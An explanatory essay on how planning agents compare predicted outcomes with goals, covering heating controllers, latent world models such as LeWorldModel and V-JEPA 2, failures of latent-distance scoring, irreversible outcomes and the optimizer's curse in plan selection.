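# The comparison problem: how an AI agent checks a predicted future against its goal

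## What an agent compares when it checks a forecast against a goal

An AI agent that plans ahead considers several courses of action before it takes one. For each, it forecasts the outcome and judges whether that outcome meets its goal. Either step can fail separately. A robot may correctly forecast a cup's final position to the millimetre and still pick the wrong plan, because the rule that compares the forecast with the goal rates the wrong position too highly.

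The judging step has no settled name, and "comparison problem" is only a description. Roboticists treat it as the choice of a planning cost. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, address parts of it as ontology identification (finding which things in an agent's model its goal refers to), the pointers problem (defining a goal in terms of things people care about but never observe directly) and eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report facts that it represents but that its cameras don't show).

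### Predict, score, choose

A house with predictive heating has all the parts. Late in the evening a search procedure, the planner, proposes some heating schedules for the night. A world model, here a small program that simulates how the house gains and loses heat, predicts the temperature that each schedule would give at seven in the morning. An evaluator turns each predicted temperature into a score, and the controller carries out the schedule with the best one. As a rule:

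> choose the plan *a* that maximises *U*(predicted state after *a*)

*U* is an evaluator with the goal built in, which takes a state and returns a number. Many papers instead use a cost, which differs only in sign, so lower is better. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) describes this loop as the general pattern of planning with world models and traces it to robotics work from 2017.

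Suppose the target is 20 degrees. With the heating off, the world model predicts 17.5. The evaluator subtracts, finds a gap of 2.5 degrees and returns a score of −2.5. An hour of heating would give 19.5 degrees and a score of −0.5, and two hours would give 21.5 and −1.5, so the controller heats for an hour. (An ordinary thermostat does something simpler: it compares the target with the temperature it measures now, and no forecast comes into it.)

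Hardly anything can go wrong in that subtraction. The reasons are so ordinary that they are easy to miss:

- The forecast and the target are values of the same variable in the same unit. Nobody has to work out which part of the forecast the number 20 refers to.
- The variable is, near enough, the thing the people in the house care about. They want a warm room, and temperature is a good measure of that.
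- Nothing else matters. The score ignores the gas bill, the noise of the boiler and everything that happens before seven.
- No search is looking for flaws in the rule. The planner picks from three schedules, and none of them makes the forecast read 20 while the room stays cold.

The comparison is harder when a robot's goal is a photograph. The robot compares two lists of numbers, one for the forecast and one for the photograph, and the distance between them may be a poor guide to how much work is left. The comparison is also harder for an agent with the goal of making diamonds, because its world model may have no variable that stands for diamond.

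Even a heating controller cannot judge a forecast by temperature alone when someone has to pay for the gas. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives an example in which a home heating and cooling controller minimises the sum, over every forecast step, of the squared gap between predicted and target state and the squared control effort. The controller in *Neural Parameter Estimation of RC Thermal Building Models for Model Predictive Control* (2026) weighs comfort, energy use and smooth operation, with the comfort weight set high so that the optimiser does not let rooms get cold to save energy. Someone has to choose these weights, and a weight that works in one place may not work in another. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) cites a simulation study of homes in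 which the trade-off between cost and discomfort shifted with the controller's model and with the season.

Controllers can also be grouped by their goals. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) contrasts controllers that keep the temperature as close to the target as possible with those that prioritize energy or cost and allow small deviations. Two such controllers could use the same world model and make the same forecasts but heat the same house differently because their goals differ.

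Predictive controllers usually carry out only the first step of the chosen plan, then measure again and replan. This limits the damage from a bad forecast, because the next measurement corrects it. It helps much less with a bad evaluation rule, because the controller uses the same rule to evaluate the new forecast.

### The forms a goal definition takes

A designer can give a goal as a number, like the target of 20 degrees, but most goals take another form, such as an example of the desired state, a description in words, a formula or a utility function.

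An example state is typically a picture of the finished job. The agent encodes this picture the same way it encodes its predictions, and prefers plans whose predicted end state is close to it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, compares this approach with predicting rewards. Its examples are the planner DINO-WM, which minimises the predicted distance to a goal, and TD-MPC2, which adds up predicted rewards and an estimate of the rewards that will follow.

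When the forecast is a description, something has to read it. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) prints the instructions it uses to have a language model do this. The model receives the goal in words, the history so far, the current observation and the predicted next observation for each candidate action. It then gives each candidate a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means very poor. The factors it is meant to consider are progress towards the goal, the value of any information the action would reveal, and whether the prediction fits the visible evidence. The instructions don't specify how much each factor counts, so the weighting depends on how the model interprets the text, whereas a heating engineer writes the weights down.

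Goals written as logical formulas are stricter because they give no credit for partial success. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents need world models*, write goals in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, such as "this state eventually occurs". In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed sequence of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. Any complete course of events makes the formula either true or false, so a robot that completes only nine of ten repair steps has failed if it hasn't also found an engineer and raised the alarm. The best agent is the one most likely to make the formula true.

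A utility function assigns a number to every possible state or history, which is what the choosing rule needs. In principle, the other forms of goal all reduce to utility functions. The number can be minus the distance from an example, one or zero for whether a formula is satisfied, or a reader's rating of the match with a description. But somebody has to choose the reduction, and the literature on world models often treats that choice as outside the main problem. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) takes the reward function as given and remarks that designing one is a separate and important engineering problem. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) complain that, in the family of world models they study, developers train the predictor first and then write the function that scores predicted futures by hand.

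Richard Ngo doubts that a utility function is the right way to represent an agent's goal. His essay *On Goal-Models* (2026) calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they score any state of the world, but usually by simple features. Someone who sets out to build a great cathedral instead has a detailed picture of how the parts should fit together, which Ngo calls a goal-model, but may have no meaningful way to say how far a given mediocre cathedral falls short of it. He suggests that such an agent keeps correcting its course towards its goal, as a rocket does towards a target. This seems plausible when the agent is close to the goal. When it is far away, as Ngo accepts, it must first choose among quite different plans by how likely each is to succeed, so it needs some way to rank them.

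Any of these forms can apply to the final state alone or to the whole course of events. If the score depends only on the temperature at seven, a night in which the house falls to 8 degrees and recovers is as good as a night at a steady 20. Kelvin-hours, a measure from building control, fix this by multiplying the size of each deviation by its duration, so four hours at three degrees below the comfort range count as 12 kelvin-hours. A score can also leave out what happens after the forecast ends. Two houses may both be at 20 degrees at seven, but one may have no fuel left to keep it warm. The decision rule in *Critiques of World Models* (Xing, Deng and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by adding up the rewards along the predicted course, then adding an estimate of the rewards that will follow the last predicted state.

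### When a plan has several possible outcomes

So far, each plan has led to one predicted state. Often, a forecast that reflects the agent's uncertainty will include several possible states, and the rule above does not yet cover that case.

Suppose the target is still 20 degrees. Plan A relies on a faulty valve and is equally likely to give 10 degrees or 30, while plan B is certain to give 18. If the agent averages each plan's outcomes and then measures the distance from the target, it chooses A, because A's average is exactly 20 and B's is 2 degrees off. If it instead measures each outcome's distance from the target and then averages the distances, it chooses B, as anyone living in the house would, because both of A's outcomes miss by 10 degrees and B's misses by only 2.

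Scoring a plan by its average outcome can make the plan look better than it is, but never worse, because the distance from the average outcome to the target is never greater than the average distance from the outcomes to the target. With squared distances, the error equals the variance of the outcomes, which is 100 for plan A and 0 for plan B. The two methods would therefore rank the plans alike if every plan had the same variance, but they can disagree when some plans are riskier than others.

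In many world models, this mistake occurs before the evaluator runs. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) points out that training on squared error pushes a model towards predicting the mean of the possible outcomes. The paper describes an agent that can reach its goal in 10 steps across ice or in 20 by a detour. The agent falls through the ice half the time, which uses up the whole episode of 50 steps. The direct path therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average, so the detour is better. But the mean of crossing and falling is a state that matches neither outcome, and a planner given only this state chooses the ice.

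Their remedy draws several possible futures for each plan and averages the scores. On four simulated navigation and arm-reaching tasks, success rose from 70.1% with one predicted future to 91.4% with eight, and drawing more than eight brought no further gain. Giving the single-future planner over 20 times as many candidate plans helped on only one of the four tasks, so too little search was not the problem. Averaging helped much less when the evaluator scored each future by its plain distance from the goal, with the extra futures adding only 6.5 points. Distance gives a good score to an agent that has fallen through the ice near the goal, and averaging does not correct that error.

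Rules other than averaging are also defensible. For example, a plan C might give exactly 20 degrees with a probability of 60% and 10 degrees otherwise. Its average distance from the target is 4 degrees, worse than plan B's 2, but it has a 60% chance of landing within a degree of the target, while B has no chance. A family should choose B, but a laboratory whose experiment only works at 20 degrees should choose C. Like the laboratory, the agents studied by Richens and colleagues maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

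Hu and colleagues tested something close to that rule, using an evaluator that estimates how likely the goal is under a given plan. In their simulated room, a dividing wall has two door slots, only one of which is open, and the agent can't see which. The goal lies just beyond the wall, between the slots. Planners that scored plans by the distance from the mean prediction to the goal succeeded in 38% and 42% of trials, because this score favoured plans that stop against the wall opposite the goal. Scoring by likelihood succeeded in 86%. Its advantage disappeared when the agent's model could predict with certainty which slot was open, and grew steadily as the odds approached even.

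### Agents with and without a separate evaluator

In some agents the evaluator is an identifiable component. This is common in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns both from rewards and with a world model that it also learns. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines such a design, in which a cost module gives each predicted situation a single number for the agent's "discomfort". One part of the module is fixed, and the other, the critic, learns to predict the fixed part's later output. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a critic scores the final predicted state against the goal, and a learned planner revises the plan in response. This planner receives information about the task only through the critic's score and its slope, so it has no independent way to detect the critic's errors.

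A language model, by contrast, has no separately trained world model or evaluator, but developers can build a loop of prediction and evaluation around one. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes two web-browsing agents built this way, WMA and WebDreamer, in which one model predicts the result of each candidate action and another model, or a prompted judge, scores it. WMA's developers found that scoring the predicted next page worked better than scoring the action by itself, which is some evidence that the forecast helps.

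A language model may also predict and judge within its own written reasoning. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write out, before it acts, what will probably happen and how likely its plan is to succeed. When they taught it this format late in training, its forecasts looked sensible but had little to do with what followed. They had to train prediction earlier, then reward the model for milestones that occurred and for confidence that matched its results. Unlike the heating controller, the model writes one forecast and one estimate and then acts, without a separate program that compares the candidates and enforces the choice of the best.

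An agent can have a world model even if no part of it is labelled as one. Richens and colleagues prove, for idealised environments that the agent observes fully, that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment, and that these predictions can be recovered from its choices alone. Agents that aim only at the next state are an exception. The theorem covers only the forecast and treats the goal as an input from outside. A language model that handles long tasks well may therefore contain a usable forecast, but the proof gives no method for finding the rule the model uses to judge it.

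## A goal given as an image: scoring plans by distance in a learned space

When a robot's goal is a photograph of the finished job, the rule it uses to judge plans is easy to find, because a programmer wrote it in a single line. With a photograph, nobody has to describe the job or design a reward, but the robot's choice of plan then depends on how it measures the difference between a predicted scene and the photograph.

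### From two images to a score

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small planner of this kind that learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards. It has two neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a list of 192 numbers, its encoding. The predictor takes an encoding and an action and outputs a forecast of the next encoding. Planning then goes as follows:

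1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal image into encodings.
2. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences.
3. For each sequence, the predictor starts from the current encoding, applies the first action, feeds the result back in with the second action, and continues to the end. It never draws an image.
4. The evaluator compares the final predicted encoding *ẑ* with the goal encoding *z*<sub>g</sub>. It subtracts one list from the other, squares each difference and adds up the squares, which gives the cost ‖*ẑ* − *z*<sub>g</sub>‖².
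5. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest costs, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. After some rounds the robot carries out the result, takes a new picture and plans again.

The released code draws 300 sequences a round, keeps the best 30, runs 30 rounds and looks 25 steps ahead.

With encodings of only two numbers, the goal might be (1, 4). A plan that ends at (2, 2) has a squared distance from the goal of 1² + 2² = 5, and a plan that ends at (1, 3) has a squared distance of 1, so the agent picks the second plan. Whether that plan leaves the robot closer to finishing the job depends on how the encoder arranges states, and neither of the two terms in LeWorldModel's training objective requires states that are far apart in the world to be far apart in the latent space. The first term penalises the gap between the predicted next encoding and the encoding of the actual next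 image. An encoder could satisfy this term by giving every image the same encoding, which would make every prediction correct and every goal look as if it had been reached. The second term prevents this by pushing the encodings to spread out in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud.

Other systems use the same loop with different parts. In *DINO-WM*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) take an encoder that already works well on ordinary photographs, leave it unchanged and train only the predictor. They also score plans by squared distance. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests on real robot arms in two laboratories that don't appear in the training data. Its planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, adds up absolute differences instead of squares, and it brought the gripper to within 4 cm of the position in the goal photograph. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the researchers also supplied two intermediate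 photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the planner worked towards each image in turn.

### Why planners gave up comparing pixels

Comparing the images themselves would be simpler. *Visual Foresight* (2018) describes one way to do this. The user marks a pixel on an object and the place where it should end up, and the planner scores each plan by the expected distance between the pixel's predicted position and that place. This measures how close the object gets to where the user wants it, but someone has to mark the pixels for every task.

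Comparing whole images needs no marking, but large objects count for more because they cover more pixels. *Know Thyself* (2021) explains that the largest moving object is often the robot's own arm, so the planner matches the arm's position in the photograph and ignores the object it should move. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) describes a related failure, in which a robot that should carry something from A to B usually goes straight to B without it because that removes pixel differences fastest.

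A learned encoding can, in principle, give the object appropriate weight. It also takes less computation, since the predictor doesn't have to generate images. But the planner still needs distance in the learned space to reflect how far a predicted state is from the goal, and on a very easy task it did not.

### LeWorldModel in two rooms

TwoRoom is a simulated floor plan, seen from above and divided down the middle by a wall with a door. The agent is a dot that has to reach the position shown in the goal image. TwoRoom is the simplest of the four tasks that Maes and colleagues tried, and the one where LeWorldModel did worse than both of its closest rivals. They suspected that the encoder was the cause, because a position takes only two numbers to describe, while training pushes the encodings to spread over 192 dimensions.

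Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined a reproduction of the model that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Prediction errors build up over time, so Singh tested whether they explained the drop by running the predictor along recorded episodes and comparing its output with the encodings of what happened. After 25 steps, the planner's maximum horizon, the predictor's error was 9% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. After 75 steps it was still only 19%.

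Singh then measured the score. He encoded images of the dot at many known positions and compared the distance between encodings with the distance on the floor, for 7,140 pairs:

| Distance on the floor (units) | Mean distance between encodings |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.92 |
| 20–40 | 18.52 |
| 40–60 | 19.68 |
| 60–80 | 20.04 |
| 80–100 | 20.61 |
| 100–120 | 20.68 |
| 120–150 | 20.60 |
| 150–300 | 19.93 |

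Most of the rise in latent distance comes in the first 40 units. The latent distance is nearly flat from about 80 units and falls beyond about 120, so a plan that carries the agent away from a distant goal can score better than one that brings it closer. Consistent with this, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started in 26 of the 37 failed trials with distant goals.

The encoding does contain the position. Singh fitted a linear formula to predict the dot's coordinates from the 192 numbers, and on new images it accounted for 99% of the variation (R² = 0.992), with an average error of 1.7 units. The squared distance between encodings is still a poor measure of how far apart two positions are, because it adds up differences across all 192 numbers, including differences unrelated to position.

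The original model has the same fault. Its latent distance correlated at 0.39 with true distance, compared with 0.43 in the reproduction, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. Singh also compared four checkpoints (saved versions of trained models). The two whose latent distance ordered positions best reached 80% and 66% of distant goals, while the other two reached 26% and 14%.

The best long-distance planner had the largest measured prediction error, so anyone choosing a world model by its prediction error would have rejected it. He adds that success fell as prediction accuracy rose, but his numbers don't quite support this, since the most accurate predictor reached 26% and a less accurate one reached only 14%.

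### Replacing only the score

If the score is at fault, changing it should help even with the same encoder and predictor. Singh tried two replacements. One is the distance between the predicted position and the goal position, each computed from its encoding with the linear formula. The other is a small network that estimates the number of steps needed to get from one encoding to another. It learned this from pairs of frames in recorded episodes and the number of frames between them, without any position data.

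| Score | Correlation with distance on the floor | Cost across the wall relative to the same distance within a room | Goals reached, 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 0.43 | 0.96 | 26% |
| Decoded position | 0.99 | 1.00 | 88% |
| Learned time-to-reach | 0.82 | 1.24 | 98% |

The best planner used the less accurate measure of distance. This is possible because that measure accounts for the wall. Suppose two points lie 20 units apart on opposite sides of the wall, each 10 units from it, with the door 60 units further along. The agent has to travel about 122 units to get from one to the other, but the distance between their decoded positions is still 20, as if the wall weren't there. The learned measure is based on how long real journeys took, so it includes the detour. For points 40 to 60 units apart, its estimates average 35 steps within a room and 45 across the wall. A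 planner needs an estimate of how hard the goal is to reach, and straight-line distance is a good substitute for that only in open space.

That argument seems geometrically right to me, but the success rates are weak evidence for it. The gap between 88% and 98% is five trials out of 50, which could be chance. The wall measurements, over about 460,000 pairs, are much stronger evidence. Most of the improvement, from 26% to 88%, came from a score that doesn't account for the wall. The main problem in these trials was that latent distance leveled off.

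With the original weights, the order reversed. The planner reached 14% of distant goals using latent distance, 70% using decoded position and only 34% using the learned measure. Singh attributes this to the learned measure having been fitted to encodings of real images, while the planner applies it to predicted ones. In the reproduction, real and predicted encodings hardly differ, and the measure's error was only 3% higher on predicted ones. The original predictor is less accurate, and with it the error was 74% higher.

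Singh retrained the measure on both kinds of encoding, which cut the rise to 11%. The 34% result already includes this fix, so the mismatch is unlikely to be the full explanation. The retraining used recorded actions, but the planner tries all sorts of actions and may favour those that the measure scores wrongly. A linear formula probably makes smaller errors on unfamiliar input.

These results come from one simple environment, with a single training run for each checkpoint. The checkpoints with good and bad distances also differ in several training settings, and Singh doesn't claim to know why the distance goes flat. Using decoded position also requires a set of images with known positions to fit the formula, which is easy to get in a simulator but much harder in a real kitchen.

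### Distance along a curved surface

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* offers a reason for the flattening. The paper maps the cost of every position in TwoRoom for a given goal, using its own trained copy of LeWorldModel. Cost was low around the goal, as it should be, but it was also low in other regions far away. In every failed trial, the agent got stuck in a region far from the goal.

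They propose that the encodings lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the 192-dimensional space. Latent distance is measured in a straight line through the space, so two points can be close by that measure but far apart along the surface, like points on neighbouring turns of a rolled-up sheet of paper. Between nearby points on the surface, the surface is almost flat and the two distances agree, which would explain why the score works only close to the goal.

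To measure along the sheet, the method takes the encodings of 5,000 training images and links two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest. The cost of a plan is then the length of the shortest path through these links from its predicted end state to the goal. Nothing needs retraining. These are the success rates at the longest distances tested (75 steps in TwoRoom, 100 in the others):

| Task | Latent distance | Distance along the surface |
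|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 27% | 95% |
| Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 81% | 100% |
| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 35% | 51% |
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 13% | 28% |

This is stronger evidence than Singh's, with 300 start-and-goal pairs per setting, and every pair in TwoRoom required going through the door. Another test replaced the predictor with the simulator, so every forecast was exact. In TwoRoom at 75 steps, planning by latent distance still reached only 19% of goals, while planning by distance along the surface reached all of them. I think this is the clearest demonstration in the literature that a bad comparison can make planning fail even when the forecast is perfect.

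Even with exact forecasts, planning by surface distance solved only 74% of the longest trials in Cube and 36% in PushT, the two tasks with objects. The paper suggests that contact is the difficulty. A gripper a few millimetres from a cube looks almost the same as one holding it, so the two states are probably close together on the surface, but only the gripper holding the cube can lift it.

A different remedy keeps the squared distance and changes the space. *LiND-JEPA* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the encoding into two parts and requires one of them to change by a linear rule when the agent acts. Across the same four tasks, the resulting model reached 69.5% of distant goals on average, 27 percentage points more than LeWorldModel. How well squared distance works therefore depends on the space that training produces.

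### When exact distance is still a poor guide

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested planning with a perfect measure of physical distance on 16 simulated manipulation tasks. The simulator served as the predictor, and the score was the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of trials when the target was also five steps ahead, and in 41% when the target was 20 steps ahead.

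The score is reliable only if every good action reduces the distance, but a gripper often has to move around an object before grasping it. If a planner predicts only the first five steps of such a detour, the score gets worse. At 20 steps, the learned world model reached 40%, about as good as the simulator, so its prediction errors hardly mattered at that range.

The agent can forecast far enough ahead to include the end of the detour, or it can aim for a closer goal. With the learned model and distant goals, the agent succeeded in 30% of episodes when it replanned every few steps, 47% when it forecast all the way to the goal, and 76% when it was given nearby intermediate goals. The intermediate photographs presumably helped V-JEPA 2-AC for the same reason. However, the intermediate goals in this study came from a demonstration by an expert who had already solved the task.

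Latent distance can also be too coarse to tell whether a plan ends close enough to the goal. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, use a cube-stacking task in which a trial succeeds only if the hand ends within 2 cm of its goal position. But when they estimated the hand's position from LeWorldModel's encoding with a linear formula, the typical error was 3.2 cm. If the encoding doesn't clearly distinguish a success from a near miss, the distance score is unlikely to do so.

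An added training term therefore trains the encoder and predictor to keep the quantities in the success test readable from their outputs. Planning is unchanged. Supervising the hand position cut its readout error to 0.14 cm, but doing this alone didn't raise the success rate on stacking. Supervising both the hand and the object raised it by 5 points, from a baseline of 30%. On two other tasks, supervising every quantity in the success test raised the success rate by about 3.5 points, and on a fourth task it brought no gain.

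These improvements are modest for such a large gain in precision. As in TwoRoom, a quantity can be readable and still have little effect on the distance. Hara and Suzuki don't study mazes or walls, so the method can complement a reachability score but not replace one.

### When training recovers the true variables

Latent distance is exactly right in at least one mathematical case. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies LeJEPA, the training method that LeWorldModel builds on. LeJEPA makes the encodings of related images, such as successive video frames, as similar as possible while keeping the whole set of encodings Gaussian.

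Suppose that the world really consists of *n* independent quantities, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, which the camera turns into images in some complicated way. From one frame to the next they change by the rule

> *z*′ = *ρz* + √(1 − *ρ*²) · noise

where *ρ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state carries over. Suppose also that the encoding has exactly *n* numbers. Then the best possible encoder under LeJEPA's objective outputs *Qz*, where *Q* is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. It recovers the true quantities up to a turn of the axes.

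This is because curved distortions are harder to predict. Each encoder output can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, and the part of degree *d* has a correlation of *ρ*ᵈ between successive frames. If *ρ* is 0.9, the first three correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. An encoder that maximises agreement must therefore be purely linear, and the Gaussian condition stops it from stretching some directions more than others.

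Rotations don't change distances, so if the predicted state and the goal go through the same encoder, the distance between their encodings equals the distance between the true states. Klindt and colleagues prove more generally that, for any cost that rotation leaves unchanged, the best plan in the latent space is also the best plan in the world. They also prove that the error grows gradually when the encoder only roughly meets the objective, and that within this class of worlds the guarantee holds only for Gaussian distributions. A computer has checked the proofs, assuming some standard background results.

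TwoRoom is far from meeting these assumptions. Its agent has two coordinates, bounded by walls, and LeWorldModel encodes them in 192 numbers. The choice of recordings also matters. When Klindt and colleagues trained an encoder on images of a two-jointed arm, with joint angles drawn to fit the theory, a linear formula recovered the angles with an R² of 0.95. With recordings of an arm carrying out tasks, R² never rose above 0.5. They suggest collecting training data by something close to a random walk, which is hard to do when the data comes from robots doing useful work.

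Even a perfect result would be of limited use here, because the theorem guarantees only the straight-line distance between true states. In TwoRoom, that distance is the decoded-position score, which does not account for the wall.

### Outcomes that cannot be undone

Every score described so far is based on one predicted endpoint of a plan, so it can miss a risk such as the fall through the ice. Sampling several futures, as Chowdhury and colleagues do, reveals the fall, but the evaluator must also score it as a disaster, which a time-to-reach measure like Singh's would not do.

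The problem is that Singh's measure is symmetric, meaning it gives the same number of steps from A to B as from B to A. Falling through the ice takes one step, so a symmetric measure must also rate climbing back out at one step. If the measure also obeys the usual rule for distances, that a detour is never shorter than the direct way, then a fall adds at most one step to the measured distance to the goal, even though an agent that falls in never gets there.

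Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train a measure in which the estimated time from one image to another can differ from the time back. Training raises the estimate between random pairs of images but limits it to one step between consecutive frames of a recording. Many recordings show an agent falling into a hole, which keeps that estimate short, but none shows an agent getting out, so nothing limits the estimate for the return. The measure then reflects which outcomes are irreversible without anyone labelling them as failures.

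On four navigation and reaching tasks, planning with eight sampled futures succeeded in 89% of trials using this directed measure, 61% using a symmetric one, and 62% using plain latent distance. However, the researchers used positions logged by the simulator to find the rare moments just before a hazard, and showed those moments to the sampler more often. A real robot may have no such log.

Scoring a plan by a single endpoint also misses the value of looking before acting. In another of their examples, two doors lead to the goal, each by a route of 10 steps, and one of them is locked at random. An agent that guesses wrong loses 8 steps, so guessing takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 18 = 14 steps on average. Visiting a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps to the route, for a total of 12. But a planner that must commit to one fixed sequence of actions can't use what the switch shows, so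 it counts the visit as 2 wasted steps. Chowdhury and colleagues let each plan include an alternative continuation that depends on what the agent will observe. In a test with a perfect simulator and exact times to the goal, this raised the success rate from 59% to 87%.

Across the nine tasks, the full method averaged 67% success, against 45% for LeWorldModel's own planner. The gains came almost entirely from navigation and reaching. The method succeeded in 0.5% of trials in which a robot arm had to carry a cube past a hole in the table. The arm fills most of the image in that task, and the encoding barely changes when the cube moves, so the planner drops the cube and matches the arm's pose in the goal photograph, much as planners that compared pixels did.

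## Choosing the best-scoring plan: how search selects for scoring errors

Latent distance errs systematically by levelling off far from the goal. A score whose errors are random and average zero can still lead a planner to choose a poor plan, because the planner scores hundreds or thousands of candidates and keeps the one with the best score. A candidate can rank first because it is good or because its score happens to be too high.

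### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans, each with a true value of 0. The evaluator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the scores fall between −1 and 1. The scores are right on average, but the planner picks the plan with the highest score, which averages about 2.5 even though the plan is worth 0. With 10,000 plans, the highest score averages about 3.9.

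*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the truly best plan, whose score is right on average. So on average, the chosen plan's score overstates its value by at least the difference in value between the two plans. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, applies this form of the result to world models.

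Plans usually differ in quality, which reduces the effect. If true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 scores averages about 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of the winner's score is error. The planner still gains by choosing the winner, whose true value averages nearly 1.8, compared with 0 for a random plan.

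The curse also weakens as the options' true values move apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options whose estimates have an error of standard deviation 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. If their true values are 1 apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At 3 apart, the shortfall is only 0.07. In a planner's search, by contrast, the candidates grow more alike from round to round. The final ones tend to be close in quality, so small errors can decide between them.

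Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each score towards the average before comparing plans. With the numbers above, that means halving every score, which corrects the planner's estimates but leaves its choice unchanged because the scores stay in the same order. The choice changes only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose plan A scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 2, and plan B scores 2 with an error of standard deviation 0.5. If true values again vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the best estimate of a plan's value is its score divided by 1 + s², where s is the standard deviation of its error. This gives 0.6 for A and 1.6 for B, so B is the better choice, but a planner that ranks by raw score picks A.

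Ranking by raw score therefore favours options with unreliable scores. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites Pennsylvania, where six of the 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times their share. A small school's average depends on few pupils, so it is more likely to be very high or very low. A learned world model's scores are unreliable for plans unlike anything in its training data, and a wide search tries many such plans. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls the planner "an adversarial consumer of its own model" for this reason.

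A pass mark selects for scoring errors just as a ranking does, even when candidates are tested one at a time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that propose changes to themselves and keep those that measure as improvements. Suppose a change makes the system worse by 1, and the measurement has an error of standard deviation 1. The change passes only if the error is above 1, and when it passes, the error averages 1.53. The change then looks, on average, like an improvement of about 0.5.

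### Executing the plans that the planner considered

These calculations assume that errors are random and independent, but a learned model's errors may be neither. Measuring how well a real planner chooses requires carrying out the plans it rejected as well as the one it picked. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) did this in simulation for DINO-WM and for JEPA-WM, a related model with the same image encoder but a different predictor.

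The study used four tasks: PointMaze (rolling a ball through a U-shaped maze), Wall (reaching the next room through a door), Push-T, and a MetaWorld task in which a robot arm reaches past a wall. At the start of each task's 144 episodes, it collected sets of 64 candidate plans, including the first and last rounds of the planner's search, and ran every candidate from the same starting state. A candidate's true cost is its final distance from the goal divided by the largest distance that counts as success, so a plan succeeds if its true cost is below 1.

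The main measure is normalised regret. The regret of a choice is its true cost minus the true cost of the best candidate in the set. Normalised regret is the regret of the top-scored candidate, summed over all episodes, divided by the average regret of a random pick, summed the same way. A value of 0 means that the top-scored candidate is always the best one, and 1 means that choosing by score is no better than chance. Suppose four candidates have true costs of 0.5, 1.1, 1.9 and 4.5, which average 2.0. If the second candidate gets the top score, the regret is 0.6. A random pick has an average regret of 1.5, so the normalised regret is 0.4, which is much better than chance even though the chosen plan fails.

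In a small search with five rounds of 64 candidates, normalised regret for JEPA-WM's finalists (the candidates in the last round) was 0.61 on PointMaze, 0.58 on Push-T and 0.38 on Wall. The score ranked first-round candidates much better on PointMaze and Push-T, with regret of 0.39 and 0.31. This is probably because the finalists were all selected by the same score, so the Remaining differences between them are the ones it measures worst. In one PointMaze episode, the planner ranked a plan with a latent distance of 0.614 ahead of one with 0.627, but the first missed the goal and the second reached it. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another family of planners. The world model distinguished good proposals from bad ones but gave uninformative rankings of the plans its own search had produced.

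Success counts show what this costs. The released search, with the settings published alongside the models, runs 30 rounds of 300 candidates. These are JEPA-WM's results:

| Task and search | Some finalist succeeds | Top-scored finalist succeeds | Random finalist succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| PointMaze, released | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| Push-T, small | 26.4% | 18.1% | 1.8% |
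| Push-T, released | 68.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

After the small search on PointMaze, a successful plan was nearly always available, but the best-scoring plan failed in more than a third of those cases. After the released search, the best-scoring plan was no more likely to succeed than a random finalist. The score was still useful during that search, which it guided and which raised a random finalist's success rate from 34.0% to 76.9%.

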